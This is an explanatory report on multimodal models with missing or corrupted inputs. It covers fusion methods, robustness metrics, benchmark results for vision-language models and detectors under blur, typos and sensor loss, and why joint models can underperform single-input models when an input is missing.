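# Noisy and missing inputs in multimodal models, and training with simulated noise and modality dropout

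## What multimodal models are and how their inputs fail

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of data. Each kind is called a modality. Examples include images, text, audio, point clouds from a laser scanner, and the separate sequences of an MRI exam. This report covers joint models, which use two or more modalities to make one prediction, such as an answer to a question about a photo or the position of a pedestrian. A single-input model uses only one modality in both training and testing.

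Extra modalities usually help because they carry different information. A camera records color and texture but not distance, while a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, records shape but gives little information about what an object is. But each added input can also fail. Lenses get dirty, people misspell words, and a patient may never have had a scan that the model uses. The survey *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists sensor faults, cost, privacy and lost data among the causes of missing modalities. In one of its examples, extreme temperature cycles broke the inclinometer on NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, and NASA had to patch the software that initialized the helicopter's navigation.

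### Two running examples

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input, such as a photograph of a kitchen table and a question about how many cups are on it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. An encoder is a network that turns raw input into vectors, which are lists of numbers that later layers operate on.

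*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 processes an image. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighboring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. A linear layer then brings the remaining 256 vectors, known as visual tokens, to the length of the language model's word vectors. The visual tokens enter the prompt along with the question, and the language model writes its answer from both.

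The other example is an object detector for cars, which locates vehicles and people in three-dimensional space. BEVFusion is a well-known design of this type ("BEV" stands for bird's-eye view), and *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One encoder computes features for each camera image. Since a photo doesn't record depth, the model predicts a probability for each of several distances at every pixel, and spreads the pixel's features along the camera's line of sight in those proportions. It then sums the features over height to produce a top-down map. A separate encoder computes features from the LiDAR points and places them on the same map. In each cell, the model joins the camera and LiDAR features end to end. A convolutional network then mixes them, and the output layers predict each object's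 center, size, orientation and velocity.

### Ways of fusing

Fusion is the step where a joint model combines what it has computed from each modality. The fusion method partly determines how a faulty input can affect the model.

Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed inputs into one long vector before any part of the model has specialized in a modality. It is simple, but *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) notes that methods with a separate encoder for each modality often perform better. BEVFusion has separate encoders and joins their outputs midway, which most writers call intermediate fusion. Terms vary, and the activity recognition paper uses "late embedding fusion" for joining the encoders' outputs just before a shared classifier. In any design that joins vectors end to end, the next layer takes a fixed number of values, so if the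 LiDAR stops working, something still has to fill its slots.

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer data, defines late fusion as giving each modality its own model and then combining the models' predictions by voting, averaging or applying a small learned combiner. If an image model gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and a model of the lab results gives it 0.5, the average is 0.7. If the lab results are missing, the system can average the remaining predictions. However, separate models cannot learn how the modalities relate. Late fusion would be useless for answering a question about how many cups are in a photo, because one model would receive only the question and the other only the photo, and averaging their guesses would not produce an answer.

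Cross-attention lets the vectors of one modality draw selectively on those of another. The model computes a query from each text vector and compares it with a key computed from each image vector. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, then uses them to mix information from the image vectors into the text vector. The word "cups" can draw mainly on the patches that show cups. Because the weights add up to one even when the photo is ruined, the text vector will still take in information from it unless the model has learned to discount it or the designers mask out its positions. Bottleneck fusion, a variant that needs less computation, passes everything the modalities exchange through a small set of shared tokens.

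Most current vision-language assistants, including Gemma 3, feed image tokens straight to the language model instead of using a separate fusion module. In Qwen 2.5 VL, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other token's vector, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The language model's ordinary attention then fuses the image with the text. If a photo is missing, the prompt is shorter and the model can still process it, but the answer may not be sensible.

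### Corrupted, missing at test time, missing in training

A corruption is damage to an input that is still present, such as blur in a photo, typos in a question or noise in a sensor. Benchmarks usually apply each corruption at several strengths, or severities. For example, in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) damage chest X-rays by blending each one with a blurred copy of itself and adding random noise. The blurred copy makes up 25% of the blend at the mild setting and 85% at the severe one.

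Detector results suggest that accuracy declines gradually as a modality loses data but collapses when the modality is missing altogether. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, Kumar and colleagues measured 68.5 mAP for BEVFusion with clean inputs. Deleting LiDAR points at random lowered this to 67.3 with 30% gone, 64.0 with 60% gone and 50.1 with 90% gone. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, removed the LiDAR input completely, and their copy of BEVFusion fell from 66.9 to 0.0 with all its cameras still working. The two groups ran separate tests, so small differences between their figures mean little, but the gap between 50.1 and 0.0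 is large. Cameras matter less to this detector. Soiled lenses lowered its score by 2.8 points in the first study, and losing every camera lowered it by 10.7 in the second.

Missing and corrupted inputs also pose different problems, because a model must predict without a missing input but estimate how much weight to give a corrupted one. Palo and colleagues compared several methods on both problems, in a task of predicting deaths in hospital within 48 hours. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. With missing inputs, their own method scored 0.798, against 0.783 for Flex-MoE, which routes each combination of available inputs to different sub-networks. With corrupted inputs, Flex-MoE scored slightly higher, at 0.859 to 0.856.

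It also matters when inputs go missing. Often the training data are complete and inputs are lost only in use. Developers can then prepare the model by removing whole modalities at random during training (modality dropout), and can compare its output with what it produces from the full example. In other cases the training data are incomplete too, because some patients never had the test or some users withheld the data. Wu and colleagues put the share of incomplete samples as high as 90% in severe cases. Incomplete training data rule out many remedies. A network cannot learn to reconstruct a missing scan from examples that never included it, and a "teacher" model with access to every input cannot guide a "student" with fewer if no complete examples exist. *ShapKO* (2026), a method for clinical data, uses one stand-in value for inputs that nobody collected and another for inputs removed on purpose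 during training.

At test time, a model may also receive modalities that were absent from its labeled training data. *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning* (McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tests models in this situation, with the new modalities either added to the ones used in training or replacing them.

A little notation makes this precise. Write a complete input with n modalities as

x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

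If modality m is missing, the model receives

x₋ₘ = (x₁, …, xₘ₋₁, ⊥, xₘ₊₁, …, xₙ),

where the symbol ⊥ marks the empty place. This is the notation of Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*. For the question about the cups, x is (photo, question), and losing the photo leaves (⊥, question). If several modalities are missing, each of their places holds a ⊥. At least one input has to survive, so a model may face 2ⁿ − 1 different combinations: 7 with three modalities, 15 with four.

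In software, a placeholder represents the missing input ⊥. According to Sui and colleagues, this is usually a special mask token, zeros in place of the features, or a learned vector. Zhang and colleagues use an empty point cloud for missing LiDAR data and all-zero images for missing camera data. Some designs need no placeholder because they combine only the available inputs.

### Measuring robustness

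The simplest measure of a fault's effect is the drop in points, which is the score on clean inputs minus the score under the fault. Another is the share of performance retained, which is the score under the fault divided by the clean score. According to the figures in *MambaFusion* (2026), its camera-LiDAR detector, trained with modality dropout, keeps 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR. By the same calculation, Zhang and colleagues' copy of BEVFusion keeps 84.0% without cameras and 0% without LiDAR.

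Points and shares can disagree about which of two models is sturdier. Zhang and colleagues tested BEVFusion in a standard version and in one trained with modality dropout, and among other faults they narrowed the LiDAR's field of view:

| Version of BEVFusion | Clean mAP | mAP with narrowed LiDAR view | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.9 | 20.2 | 46.7 | 30.2% |
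| Modality dropout | 56.1 | 11.8 | 44.3 | 21.0% |

The dropout version lost fewer points under the fault, but the standard version retained a larger share of its original score. The share is the better measure here because the standard version also detects more under the fault, and the dropout version lost fewer points because its score was lower to begin with. Shares can also mislead, since a detector that scores 10 on a clear day and 9 in fog retains 90% of its score but is still a bad detector. Raw scores should always be reported alongside either measure.

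To summarize results across several possible faults, McKinzie and colleagues compute a model's score on every combination of modalities it might receive and report both the average and the minimum. The two measures can rank models differently. UniTR, another detector in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, scores 62.4 without cameras and 0.1 without LiDAR, while BEVFusion with modality dropout scores 44.1 and 12.1. UniTR has the higher average, 31.25 compared with 28.1, but a much lower minimum. An unweighted average also gives every fault the same weight, although faults in real sensors are rarely equally likely.

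Some researchers test a model by removing the same modality from every example, which shows how much the model depends on it. Others remove modalities at random. *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recognizing emotion from text, voice and video, does both. Its random tests use a set missing rate, the fraction of all modality slots in the dataset that are empty. The rate cannot exceed two thirds because every example keeps at least one of its three modalities. The benchmark reports the mean score across conditions and the standard deviation, which measures how steady the scores are. The standard deviation means little alone, since a model that does equally badly in every condition has a standard deviation of zero.

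The standard measure for missing inputs is the missing-modality gap, which is a joint model's score with all inputs minus its score with one removed. Sui and colleagues measured it for 27 pairings of a text-and-image model with a dataset, removing the image each time. They scored the models by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, on a 100-point scale. The gap averaged 4.74 points and ranged from 0.08 to 20.29. A small gap may mean that the model copes well without the image, or that it never made much use of the image. A large gap is also ambiguous, because some of the loss may be unavoidable. For example, a model can't count the cups in a photo it doesn't have.

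### Where the ideas came from

Research on fusing modalities predates deep learning. The survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017) traces it back to the early 1990s. By then, engineers of aircraft and industrial plants had long worked on fault-tolerant sensor fusion, in which a system compares redundant instruments and discounts one that disagrees with the rest. In the mid-2000s, researchers who combined faces and voices to recognize emotion found that microphone noise or a blocked camera had spoiled part of their recordings. Wu and colleagues count these researchers' models among the early attempts to cope with a missing modality.

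Two later ideas came from work on single-input networks. Geoffrey Hinton, Nitish Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. It randomly switches off individual units of a network during training so that no unit can depend too heavily on another. Modality dropout does the same to entire inputs. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on fifteen kinds of damage, including blur, noise, fog and compression, at five severities each. Many later multimodal benchmarks keep that format and also damage the text or the data from other sensors.

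## How image blur, typos and other noise degrade vision-language models

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. In Gaussian blur, which most of the tests below use, the closest pixels get the most weight, and a number σ, measured in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. Large shapes stay recognizable, while thin lines, small print and sharp edges fade. In the photo of the kitchen table, a lightly blurred cup still looks like a cup, but two overlapping cups can merge into one shape, and the model then miscounts them.

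### From a blurred photo to a wrong answer

Resizing may remove some of the blur in a photo before the model processes it. Many vision-language models shrink photos to a fixed size, which shrinks the blur too. If a photo is 3,360 pixels wide with a blur of σ = 5 pixels, reducing it to 336 pixels leaves a blur of σ = 0.5 pixels. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested this on three models that take images of 224 or 336 pixels. Blur and noise had almost no effect on how much the models relied on the photo when added at full size, but the same amounts had a clear effect when added after resizing. A benchmark that blurs the original photo can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

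The blur that remains changes the pixels in each patch, which changes the vectors that the encoder computes. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the damage with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify the main object in a photo from a model's internal vectors. For LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a probe on the encoder's output scored 97.3% on clean photos and 89.7% on photos with noise, blur or snow. The score fell from 96.6% to 88.2% for a probe placed after the layer that connects the encoder to the language model, and from 94.1% to 87.3% for the model's written answers. So most of the damage was already present in the encoder's output, and the language model did not repair it.

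The language model also favors some answers even without an image. If someone asks how many cups are on a kitchen table but provides no photo, it may still answer "two", because that is a common number. Researchers call this tendency the model's prior, and it influences the answer more as the photo gets less clear.

Vankadaru and DuTell measured this with pictures that contradict the prior. In one, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. For each of eleven open models, they checked whether the answer that matches the image beat the answer that matches the prior, and they fitted this equation:

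logit P(image wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The clarity τ equals 1/(1 + σ²) under blur, so it is 1 for a clean image and approaches 0 as the blur grows. The term π measures the model's bias toward the expected answer when it has no image, and c is a constant. The fitted a was positive for all eleven models, which means degrading the image moved their answers toward the prior. A stronger prior had a clear effect in ten of them.

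For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31. A blur of σ = 4 at the model's input size gives τ = 1/17, which multiplies the odds by about 0.42. If the image's answer would win 73% of the time with a clear picture, the equation predicts 53% with the blurred one. The equation describes only an average tendency and can't predict single answers, because clarity and prior strength together account for 3% to 10% of the variation between cases.

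The location of the blur matters too. Vankadaru and DuTell took heavily blurred pictures and restored only the object that contradicted the prior. The nine models they tested this way then gave the answer that matched the image 10 to 35 percentage points more often. Restoring an equally large area elsewhere changed little. A small blurred patch over the cups may therefore do more harm than a large one over the wall behind them.

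A user may not notice that noise has degraded an answer, because the answer can be just as fluent as before. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three open models on twelve benchmarks with increasingly strong blur. Even when the outlines of objects were no longer recognizable, the models did not consistently decline to answer or report that the image was unreadable. On many questions they gave the same answer at all seven levels of blur. Steady accuracy under blur therefore does not necessarily mean that a model handles blur well, since some of its answers may never have depended on the lost detail.

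### Which kinds of damage cost the most

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 49 kinds of image damage, leaving the questions unchanged. They applied 42 of these at low, mid and high severity. The other seven, such as turning a picture upside down, have no severity levels, so there were 133 settings in total (42 × 3 + 7).

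The researchers used samples from two multiple-choice tests. The 869 questions from MMBench are mostly about what is visible in a picture. The 532 from MMMU-Pro require expert knowledge and reasoning in subjects from pharmacy to music. The main averages cover the nine models that answer immediately and exclude two "thinking" versions of Qwen, which reason at length first.

The table gives the average points two of the families lost on MMBench. Glass blur scrambles neighboring pixels to imitate frosted glass. An elastic transform warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, and shot noise resembles the grain in photos taken in poor light.

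| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | mid | high | InternVL3.5: low | mid | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement (upsampling) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic transform | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Coarse pixels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

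How bad an image looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how much it will lower a model's score. Across the nine models, the mildest glass blur, which most people would barely notice, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while making the image very dark lowered them by 1.6. The 1.6 average may be too low, because the paper's own breakdown gives 4.0 for the Qwen models, but even 4.0 is only about half the drop from glass blur. Enlarging the image sixfold caused the largest drop, 33.9 points, and was the worst setting on MMBench for every model.

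That result is surprising because enlarging a picture by interpolation shouldn't remove anything from it. Saxena and colleagues suggest that interpolation changes the fine statistics of each patch, so the encoder receives patches unlike those it was trained on. Warping and pixel scrambling would do the same, while darkening or compressing a picture leaves the arrangement inside each patch mostly intact. This explanation fits the ranking, but the researchers did not test it directly. The way each model's software resizes very large pictures could also contribute.

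Another oddity of glass blur is that it does less harm at higher severities. The only parameter the researchers list as changing with severity is the width of the blur. Perhaps a wider blur smooths over the scrambled pixels that cause the harm.

Within a single type of corruption, severity is a better guide to the harm done. On MMBench, the rank correlation between severity and points lost averaged 0.71, though in 30% of cases at least one increase in severity reduced the loss. On MMMU-Pro, the correlation was 0.34 and the share of such cases was 56%. But many of the losses on MMMU-Pro amount to a handful of questions, so chance alone would often put three severities in the wrong order.

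Some of the on-or-off changes also caused large drops. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colors lowered them by 10.1. These figures probably overstate the models' weakness, because the answer key is still based on the original picture. For example, a model that correctly reports the color of a car in a color-inverted picture is marked wrong.

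Larger models were not reliably more robust. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, lost more than 10% of its clean score in 8.3% of the MMBench settings, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 3.8%. Extra reasoning did not help much either. On MMMU-Pro with clean images, the thinking version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.0%, and the version that answers immediately scored 35.2%. Under the worst corruption for each, the scores fell to 26.9% and 26.2%. This erased nearly all of the advantage of reasoning, presumably because the model was reasoning from a misread image.

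### Visual gain and relative corruption error

A loss of five points can be trivial or serious, depending on how much the image contributed in the first place. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model without images. Visual gain is their name for the missing-modality gap when the image is the missing input, so it equals clean accuracy minus accuracy without images. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models can get much of their score from the text. Dividing the loss under a corruption by the visual gain gives the relative corruption error:

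relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the corruption) / visual gain × 100%.

Qwen3-VL-4B scores 88.4% on MMBench with clean images and 40.2% without images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The worst corruption, enlarging the images, lowers its score by 26.3 points to 62.1%. The relative corruption error is this drop divided by the visual gain (26.3/48.2), or about 55%, so the enlarged images helped the model less than half as much as the clean ones.

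At 100%, the model would score the same without the corrupted image. Above 100%, it would score higher without the image, which would be a good reason for a developer to discard it and ask the user for a new one.

Saxena and colleagues found two settings with a relative corruption error above 100%, both for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro. Strong enlargement and strong warping each lowered the model's score by 7.4 points, which is 104% of its visual gain of 7.1 points. They call these corruptions "truly adversarial", but the 0.3-point difference is only one or two questions, which is weak evidence for that claim. The same model's average relative corruption error on this test was −6.8%, meaning that corrupted images slightly raised its score on average, again by only a few questions. Dividing by such a small visual gain makes chance fluctuations look large.

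The measure is more useful when the visual gain is large. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a model that scored 92% on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions. It scored 54% with no image, and 85% and 81% under two blur conditions. Its visual gain was 38 points, so the blur removed 18% of that gain in the first condition and 29% in the second.

### What typos do to a question

A language model receives text in pieces rather than letter by letter, and a typo changes those pieces. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into common words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and the model has a vector for each piece. A common word like "cups" is often a single piece, but a misspelling is usually missing from the vocabulary, so the tokenizer breaks it into several fragments that rarely appeared in that order in the model's training data. A typo can also produce a different word. Swapping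 two letters turns "cups" into "cpus", so a question about how many cups are on the table becomes one about computer processors.

When a question contains a typo, the rest of the question or the photo may reveal what the user meant. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (Ryan, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about "sknuks" alongside a picture of a skunk. Here the two inputs overlap, so the picture shows which animal the user meant. But a photo of a table can't show whether a garbled word was "left" or "right", so the model may answer a different question from the one the user asked.

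*See the Text* (2025) tested whether a small Qwen model could restore words whose letters were out of order. The model succeeded in 10.9% of 3,200 cases when it received the letters as ordinary text and 11.9% when it received them as a picture, which bypasses the tokenizer. A version adapted to read text from pictures reached 12.5%. These small gains suggest that the unfamiliar fragments produced by the tokenizer are not the main problem. But restoring a scrambled word in isolation is harder than understanding a typo in a sentence, so these scores don't show how often typos cause wrong answers.

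Researchers simulate typos in several ways. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) replaces letters with their neighbors on the keyboard, and also drops words or moves phrases around. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) selects each character with a probability of 8%, 18% or 35%, then either deletes it or replaces it with a random letter or digit. At 8%, about two thirds of five-letter words stay unchanged. At 35%, only about one in nine does, an error rate few people reach when typing. Neighboring-key errors are closer to real use, but random replacements are better for finding the error rate at which a model fails.

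Ryan and colleagues tested how noise in the text or image affects five small models, from 256 million to 8 billion parameters. They used GQA, a set of questions about everyday photos. At each of five severities, they either inserted, dropped and replaced random characters in the text or added three kinds of noise to the image. They measured the change in each model's score relative to its score without added noise.

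Mild image noise occasionally raised a model's score above its score on clean inputs. The researchers also trained versions of the models on data in which 25% or 50% of the examples had an added caption, so that the text repeated some of what the image showed. These versions were generally steadier than the originals but still performed poorly when the text was corrupt. In a separate test with misleading pictures and questions, the SmolVLM models trained with the most captions made 38% fewer errors that the researchers traced to the image, but 15% more that they traced to language and 43% more with mixed causes. Overall accuracy rose slightly. A model that learns to rely on its text can handle bad images better, but it is then more vulnerable to bad text.

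These experiments can't show whether typos or image noise harm the models more. Severity 3 for typos and severity 3 for noise have no common unit, so which one looks worse depends largely on the settings the researchers chose.

### When the text and the image disagree

If one source is noisy and the other is clean, a model should rely more on the clean one. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether models do this. They gathered 2,765 questions, each with a photo or scanned document and a short passage that supports a different answer. For a question about the sky's color, for example, the photo shows a blue sky and the passage describes a gray one. They blurred the image at six levels, from σ = 0 to 32, and replaced from 0% to 100% of the passage's words with random ones, also at six levels,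 which gave 36 combinations for each question. They left the questions unchanged so that only the evidence was noisy.

Blurring the image made all four small open models more likely to give the passage's answer, and scrambling the passage made them more likely to give the image's answer, which is a sensible response to noise. The shift was usually gradual, but on scanned documents a blur of σ = 2 was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the passage's, probably because even slight blur makes small print illegible.

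An ideal observer does more than move in the right direction. It treats each source as a separate piece of evidence and adds up their strengths. Let π₀ be the model's log-odds for the passage's answer over the image's answer when it sees only the question. Let e_T be the change in these log-odds when it also reads the passage, and e_V the change when it sees the image instead. With both sources present, an ideal observer's log-odds would be

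s = π₀ + e_T + e_V.

Barua and colleagues compared this with a version in which each source has a weight of its own:

s = π₀ + β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V.

They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was noisy, then predicted the cases where both were. The weighted version explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences, compared with 48% to 72% for the ideal observer and 45% to 61% for a third rule, which follows whichever source the model finds more convincing by itself. So the models combine their sources instead of picking one, but weight them incorrectly.

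The direction of the bias depends on the model. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave the passage 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of the image. Qwen2.5-VL gave the passage more weight than the image, up to 1.45 times as much, and Gemma 3 was close to even on two of the three datasets. For example, suppose that there is no prior preference and that the passage and the image support different answers, each alone making its own answer four times as likely as the other. An ideal observer would be undecided. With weights of 0.6 for the passage and 1 for the image, the log-odds of the passage's answer are 0.6 × 1.39 − 1.39 = −0.55, which is a probability of 37%.

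These weights also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models favor text or images. With clean inputs, the passage's evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's, because the passage states its answer outright while the model has to interpret the image. A model can therefore follow the text most of the time even though it gives images more weight. This differs from modality dominance, in which training leaves one input underused.

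The comparison has a weakness as a test of good judgment, because Barua and colleagues measured e_T and e_V from the model's own answers to each source. If a model is far too confident about what it sees in a blurred photo, an "ideal" observer would treat that confidence as strong evidence. A model could therefore match the formula perfectly and still rely too much on a bad picture.

### Evidence that models resist everyday noise

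Chandhok and colleagues describe vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, and suggest that this is because such flaws are common in the models' training data. A model trained on billions of web images will have processed many that are compressed, dark or slightly out of focus.

Much of the data fits this view. In Saxena and colleagues' MMBench tests, low-severity corruption lowered scores by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption. Strong JPEG compression, which is very common on the web, barely lowered scores, while scrambled pixels, which are rare there, reduced them a lot. However, the same pattern would appear if the arrangement of pixels within patches mattered instead. Separating the two explanations would require training comparable models with and without the flawed pictures. A later section covers whether training on some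 corruptions protects against others.

*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) also reports small effects. A model with no repairs applied scored between 55.3% and 61.3% on GQA under five kinds of image damage at three severities. The strongest blur gave the lowest score. Accuracy on overexposed photos rose with severity, from 56.8% to 60.5%.

In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 500 million, on blurred versions of 100 images that both had handled correctly. Each model failed on three of the blurred images, which is too few failures to show that the two are equally robust.

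Some models appear robust to corrupted images only because they already perform poorly on clean ones. In Chandhok and colleagues' tests, the older model BLIP-2 scored 38.0% on clean photos and 38.2% on corrupted ones. The probe on its encoder fell from 98.0% to 95.2%, so the corruption did affect the encoder. But BLIP-2's answers made so little use of the image that corrupting it barely changed the model's score.

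### The strongest closed models

Most of these results come from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because researchers can run them cheaply and inspect their internal vectors. The few tests of closed models are harder to interpret. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested several models on science questions with blurred, low-contrast, cropped or rotated images. On chemistry questions from the ScienceQA test, GPT-4.1 fell from 85.1% to 80.3% on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 58.0% to 53.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 58.5% to 43.6%. InternVL2.5-8B, a much smaller open model, lost only about one point.

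These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. On a harder set of multiple-choice chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with clean images, which is worse than guessing. Rehman and Shafique got the same result in repeated runs and argue that it isn't evidence of a programming error. But the score probably reflects the format of the model's answers more than its knowledge of chemistry, and the same problem could have affected its other scores.

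Vankadaru and DuTell's November 2026 study includes three newer closed models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When pictures contradicted expectations, blur and noise pushed all three toward the expected answer, as in the open models. The surprising object itself mattered here too. The models kept the answer shown in the image in 83% to 91% of cases when the researchers cropped the picture to that object, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size.

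So the basic tendency extends to strong recent models, at least for surprising pictures. Results from small open models do not establish how large the effect is in strong models on ordinary questions. They are even weaker evidence about typos, since Vankadaru and DuTell degraded only the images. A larger language model may be much better at working out what a misspelled question means.

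## Why a joint model can do worse than a single-input model when an input is lost

Suppose a team trains one model on images and text, and another on the text alone. If the images later become unavailable and both models have to predict from the same text, the joint model often does worse, even though it had more to learn from. Lost information cannot explain the difference, because both models have the same information at test time.

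### A text-only model against a joint model without its images

Sui and colleagues measured their missing-modality gaps in an October 2026 study of this puzzle. They tested nine model designs on each of three datasets, giving 27 settings. Six of the designs connect a text encoder to an image encoder by concatenation, by cross-attention or through a gate, a small network that sets how much each modality contributes. Two use CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and the last uses BLIP-2. In Hateful Memes, the model must decide whether a meme is hateful. In SNLI-VE, it must decide whether a sentence is true of a photo, and in IU-XRay, it must sort chest X-rays and their written reports into two classes.

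For every joint model, the researchers trained a text-only counterpart with the same architecture. Its image branch received a blank input in training as well as in testing, so the two models differ only in whether they had images to learn from. In 26 of the 27 settings, the joint model with images came first, the text-only model second, and the joint model without images last. In the other setting the first two tied. The text-only model beat the joint model without images in all 27. These are six of the results, in F1 points:

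| Design and dataset | Joint model, with images | Text-only model | Joint model, images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |
| Gate, SNLI-VE | 86.53 | 82.31 | 71.70 |
| BLIP-2, SNLI-VE | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 |
| Cross-attention, Hateful Memes | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 |
| CLIP with averaging, IU-XRay | 78.00 | 77.97 | 74.30 |
| Concatenation, Hateful Memes | 69.46 | 68.99 | 68.96 |

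The text-only score splits the missing-modality gap into two parts. If J is the joint model's score with images, J₋ its score without them, and T the text-only model's score, then

J − J₋ = (J − T) + (T − J₋).

The first part is what the images add to the text. The second is how much worse the joint model does than a model that never had images. Averaged over the 27 settings, the first part accounts for 1.43 points of the 4.74-point gap and the second for 3.31. So about 70% of the average gap has some cause other than missing information.

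A few large values raise that average. The median shortfall is only 1.38 points, and SNLI-VE accounts for more than two thirds of the total. The difference of 0.03 points in the last row of the table is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Most models also had little room to drop on Hateful Memes. If half the memes are hateful, answering "hateful" every time gives an F1 of 66.7, and most scores on that dataset are between 66 and 70 with or without images.

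The high text-only scores on SNLI-VE are suspicious too, since a model without the photo shouldn't be able to tell whether a sentence describes it. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the sentences can give away the answer, so they ran further tests, including one on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photos. Over ten runs, the joint model averaged 50.8% with images and 38.9% without them, while the text-only model averaged 47.2%. Most of the joint model's 11.9-point drop was again its shortfall against the text-only model (8.3 points).

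The researchers also tested the joint model with the cross-attention design by removing the text instead of the image. Without text, it scored 1.7 to 4.3 points below an image-only model on all three datasets. On SNLI-VE, the image-only model scored 68.74 with no variation between runs, which suggests that it gave every example the same answer. If so, the joint model without text did worse than a model that always gives the same answer.

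### Angles between weights

Sui and colleagues compared the weights of each joint model with those of its text-only counterpart to find out what training on images had changed. A layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, and its output depends strongly on a few directions in the input and only slightly on the rest. The strong directions span a subspace, as two directions span a plane.

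Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. Take two sheets of card lying flat on top of each other and tilt one by 20 degrees about a shared edge. Along the edge the sheets still agree, so the first angle is 0°. Across the edge they differ, so the second is 20°. For layers with many inputs, let the columns of V_J and V_T be the k strongest input directions of the joint and the text-only model. The angles are then

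θᵢ = arccos σᵢ(V_Jᵀ V_T), for i = 1, …, k,

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product, a number between 0 and 1. An average angle of 0° means that both layers respond most to the same directions, and 90° means that their strongest directions have nothing in common.

In the cross-attention model that lost 20.29 points on SNLI-VE, the average angle was 16° in an attention layer where text and image interact, and less than 2° in the final classifier. Across all 27 settings, the average angle in the interaction layers correlated at 0.91 with the missing-modality gap, with both rescaled within each family of models. Without rescaling, the correlations within the three larger families were 0.86 to 0.93.

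The association is strong, but it doesn't show that the rotated weights cause the loss. The gap includes J − T, the part that reflects useful information in the images. A joint model that makes good use of images needs different interaction layers from a model whose image input was always blank. The angle may therefore partly measure how much a model uses its images, and it would then correlate with the gap even if the rotation did no harm.

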